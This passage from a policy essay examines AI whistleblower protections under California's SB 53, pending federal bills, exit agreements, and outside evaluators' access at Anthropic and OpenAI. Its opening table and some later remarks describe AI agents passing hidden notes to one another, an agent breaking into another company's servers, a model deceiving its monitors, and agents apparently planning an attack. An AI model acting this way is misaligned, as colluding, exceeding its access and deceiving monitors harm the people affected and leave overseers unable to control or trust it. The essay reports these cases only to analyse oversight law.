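
| What the researcher has noticed | Must the developer report it as an incident? | Does the law protect the researcher who reports it to the state? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents leave each other notes, and nobody knows why | No | Probably not |
| An agent breaks into another company's servers and hurts nobody | Usually not | Only with good reason to think that the developer broke a law, or, for covered employees, that there is a catastrophic danger |
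| A model in ordinary use deceives its monitors, and the risk of catastrophe is clearly higher | Yes, within 15 days | Yes for covered employees, and for others if they have reason to think the developer failed to report it |
| A planned test could cause a catastrophe, but nothing has happened yet | No | Yes, for covered employees |
| A large developer breaks its own published safety framework | No | Yes, for any employee |

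The notes were the most important case in 2026. Marek doesn't have to be right to get protection, but he needs a reason to connect what he saw with something on the scale of 50 deaths, and early on he may have only a question. LawAI fears that the high threshold will keep people quiet, because the harm from a new kind of system is hard to estimate. It also notes that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths.

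Marek may do better to look for a promise his employer has broken. If the company stated in its framework that it monitors every internal test, he can check whether the monitor was on. If it was off, he can report that fact without estimating the chance of a disaster. Priya can report it too, because the older law covers her.

This is probably the most practical route for someone with an uncertain worry, but it depends on a framework that the developer writes. Phrases like "appropriate monitoring" give an employee little to cite, and the risk of reports gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer them. SB 53 limits this problem a little by requiring large developers to publish and justify any material change to the framework within 30 days.

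### Proving retaliation

An employee who claims to have been punished for a report must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This helps employees when the developer had mixed motives, as when a manager dismisses a critic for a real policy violation that managers overlook in most other staff. The developer would have to show that it would have dismissed the critic anyway, and its treatment of other staff would become evidence.

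A court can also issue a temporary order before the case ends. In deciding whether to do so, it must consider whether the employee's punishment would frighten other covered employees. Such an order could matter more to the remaining staff than damages awarded years later.

LawAI puts the official fine at up to $10,000 per violation, which is 0.002% of the revenue at which a developer counts as "large". A lawsuit by the employee is a greater risk to the developer, because the employee can recover damages and legal fees.

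These protections still leave out much that safety staff worry about. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Harm to children from a chatbot doesn't fit SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so to use California's protections she would probably have to show that she had reported a suspected breach of law.

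Some employees may not know they have these rights. SB 53 requires developers to post a notice of them at work or send one every year. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the law as a whole but welcomes this requirement.

### New York, Illinois and the bill in Congress

Researchers in New York may be better protected, at least on paper. According to LawAI, the state's general whistleblower law covers contractors and warnings about dangers that break no law, and significant harm to one person is enough to qualify. New York and Illinois have also passed safety laws for frontier developers, and New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027. Whether a researcher can safely give a warning can therefore depend on where they work, even when two offices of the same company share the same models.

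The European Union's whistleblower directive also goes further than California law by protecting a whistleblower's family. LawAI thinks this matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both partners in a couple often work in AI. A researcher who would risk her own job to report a danger may stay silent if doing so could also put her husband's job at risk.

No federal law gives general protection to private-sector AI staff who report dangers. Sayidali and colleagues write that the federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, while the laws for private companies cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud. They conclude that it is unclear whether any law would have protected a hypothetical employee who foresaw the Hugging Face attack and warned the government.

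Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. He introduced it on May 15, 2025, and the Senate sent it to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, lists a letter from 22 groups urging the committee's chairman to support the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The whistleblower bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

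The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, either within the company or outside it, without having to identify a broken law. A developer could not use an arbitration clause to keep a resulting dispute out of court.

Sayidali and colleagues say that courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe, so a warning about an attack on one company might qualify. This threshold is much lower than California's. But the danger must still be specific, and odd notes in a shared service do not show a specific danger. Even this bill would protect a researcher who had worked out what the agents were planning more than the colleague who first noticed the notes.

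### Bills that would replace state incident rules

Other proposals in Congress would change what AI companies have to report. In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a small number of congressional offices. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the bill would make developers report critical incidents to the US Commerce Department, override state rules on incident reporting, and keep protections for whistleblowers. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about certain imminent dangers. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), calls the bill an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals.

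Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who wants more outside pressure on AI companies, says Anthropic's draft bill would undo most of the main AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended a single national standard for incident reports. thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a statement in which Cimino says that states would keep their whistleblower laws and that Anthropic will revise the wording on what states would lose.

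A single federal standard would make it clear to a developer with offices in three states what to report and to whom, but it would weaken whistleblower laws if it removed the state duties they rely on. Priya's protection in California depends on her reasonable belief that her employer has broken a law. If the state's deadline no longer applied, she would need to point to a breach of the federal one, so her protection would depend on how Congress wrote it. California's attorney general would also find it harder to check a whistleblower's story without the developer's own reports to compare it with.

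The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would also require developers to report safety incidents. The office of one sponsor, the Democrat Lori Trahan, said the bill would bring the three states' frontier laws under federal control, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since been rewriting it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her new version would override only less strict state laws and would expand incident reporting. Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by December 1. Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, so she may no longer need his support.

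An earlier draft of the bill, which Trahan and her co-author circulated in June, would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, systems and personnel, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Employees now need their employer's permission to speak to such an auditor, but under the draft they would have been helping their employer obey the law by doing so.

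### The fight over OpenAI's exit agreements

Much of this legislation goes back to a dispute in 2024. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company wanted him to sign a promise never to disparage it. He refused, and Sayidali and colleagues report that this put nearly $2 million of his vested equity (shares he had already earned) at risk. The law gave him little help, but OpenAI backed down after the press covered the story.

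Agreements like this deter criticism even if the company never enforces them, because a researcher who might want to criticise her employer one day has to consider the shares she could lose. The amount grows the longer she stays, so the deterrent would be strongest for the people who know the most.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because these focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

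SB 53 addresses part of that complaint. A developer in California can no longer make or enforce a contract that stops a covered employee from telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a catastrophic danger. But SB 53 does not protect someone who warns the public, as Kokotajlo wanted to do. Its definition of a covered employee also does not mention former employees, whereas the federal bill explicitly includes them. Grassley's office still cites restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements as a reason for the federal bill.

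The law has gone furthest in protecting private warnings to officials. This is defensible because officials can keep trade secrets confidential and investigate before the public panics. It works less well if officials can't act. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when no law has been broken. A researcher whose warning leads to no action may have to choose between silence and an unprotected statement to the press.

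### Who may talk to outside assessors

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with roughly the access of an employee. Such an evaluator might be the ideal person for a researcher with a vague worry to ask, because evaluators understand the technology and talking to one is less drastic than calling the attorney general.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that METR had begun work on these terms. METR's six people have company laptops, office space and internal access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about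 how it may deal with staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Which employees may speak freely | Staff in general, whom Anthropic encourages to share information | Those whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| What happens if someone else approaches the assessors | No reported requirement to tell Anthropic | Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
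| What the assessors may publish | Their own findings, without company approval | Two reports, with limits on what they learned from staff |
| What the company may remove | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, among a few narrow categories | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says that Anthropic wants staff to treat METR like colleagues who work on alignment risks. That gives an employee a good answer if a manager later asks why she was talking to outsiders, but it doesn't make the conversation confidential, and her team may see her walk over to METR's desks. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, but Reuters does not report that Anthropic agreed to this.

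An Anthropic employee who reports a danger to an outside evaluator has to rely on the company's promise not to retaliate, because SB 53 doesn't list evaluators among the people she can tell with legal protection. LawAI notes that the law doesn't protect evaluation firms from retaliation either. METR can publicly challenge a redaction, but a developer that disliked the result could decline to invite it back.

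Because of the ban on discussing model architecture, Anthropic's staff face the same problem Balesni had at OpenAI. A researcher who fears that a new design will make a model's reasoning harder to read must explain the danger without describing the design.

OpenAI's terms are much less useful to a worried employee. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report, explains the rule about approved staff. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, OpenAI will be brought in before the two can properly talk. An anonymous channel would serve that employee better. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other staff, but this helps only if they already know whom to ask for.

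Even an approved employee can't be sure that her warning will become public. According to Apollo's terms, as thezvi quotes them, Apollo may not publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This rule has a reasonable basis, since employees misremember things and see only part of a project, and a stray remark could turn into an official finding. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. But nobody can yet confirm an early worry, and asking OpenAI to confirm it might reveal who had been talking.

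Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees. None can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff might be discussing a problem that an assessor has missed. The projects are also narrow. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, although it had asked to examine internal incidents as well. Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI is breaking its own safety commitments, the kind of breach that an ordinary employee could most easily report.

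OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such programmes and that it expects to deepen these relationships. The three researchers it dismissed in October believe OpenAI has retreated from Sam Altman's promise. They are not neutral, but the published terms support them on this point, because an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and had no access to Slack would struggle to do her job. Anthropic's other evaluators also have less access than METR. SecureBio, which reviews the risk of biological and chemical weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

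### Researchers who have spoken in public

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face attack, and warned that some of the people building AI see a real chance that it will kill everyone. He later told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Hindustan Times reprinted, that the report had shocked him. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed slower development soon after he resigned, though by then they had other reasons to do so.

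His resignation is good evidence of what one well-placed person believed, and some evidence about his colleagues. It is little evidence of whether Anthropic would have punished him for raising the same fears at work. It also shows how useful a published investigation can be, because he was alarmed by an outside report about a competitor, whose internal warnings he could never have seen.

Wiblin argues that public objections by staff work better than people expect because companies fear losing talent. This is plausible, but that fear protects some staff more than others. A senior researcher whom three rivals would like to hire can risk being blunt. A new employee on a work visa or a short-term contractor has much less bargaining power, and may see things that the senior researcher doesn't.

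Public testimony comes from people who decided that speaking was worth the risk. The 13 who signed the 2024 letter may have been unusually worried, brave or well off, and the letter doesn't show how many colleagues agreed with them. Korbak's report that OpenAI staff are now afraid to raise concerns has the same weakness, because frightened staff are more likely than others to confide in him.

An anonymous survey would reach quieter staff, but it could instead understate distrust if those who distrust the reporting channel are less likely to answer. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 employees, half distrust the channel. If 10% of them answer, along with 40% of those who trust it, only 50 of the 250 replies will express distrust. Managers will see a figure of 20% when the true figure is 50%.
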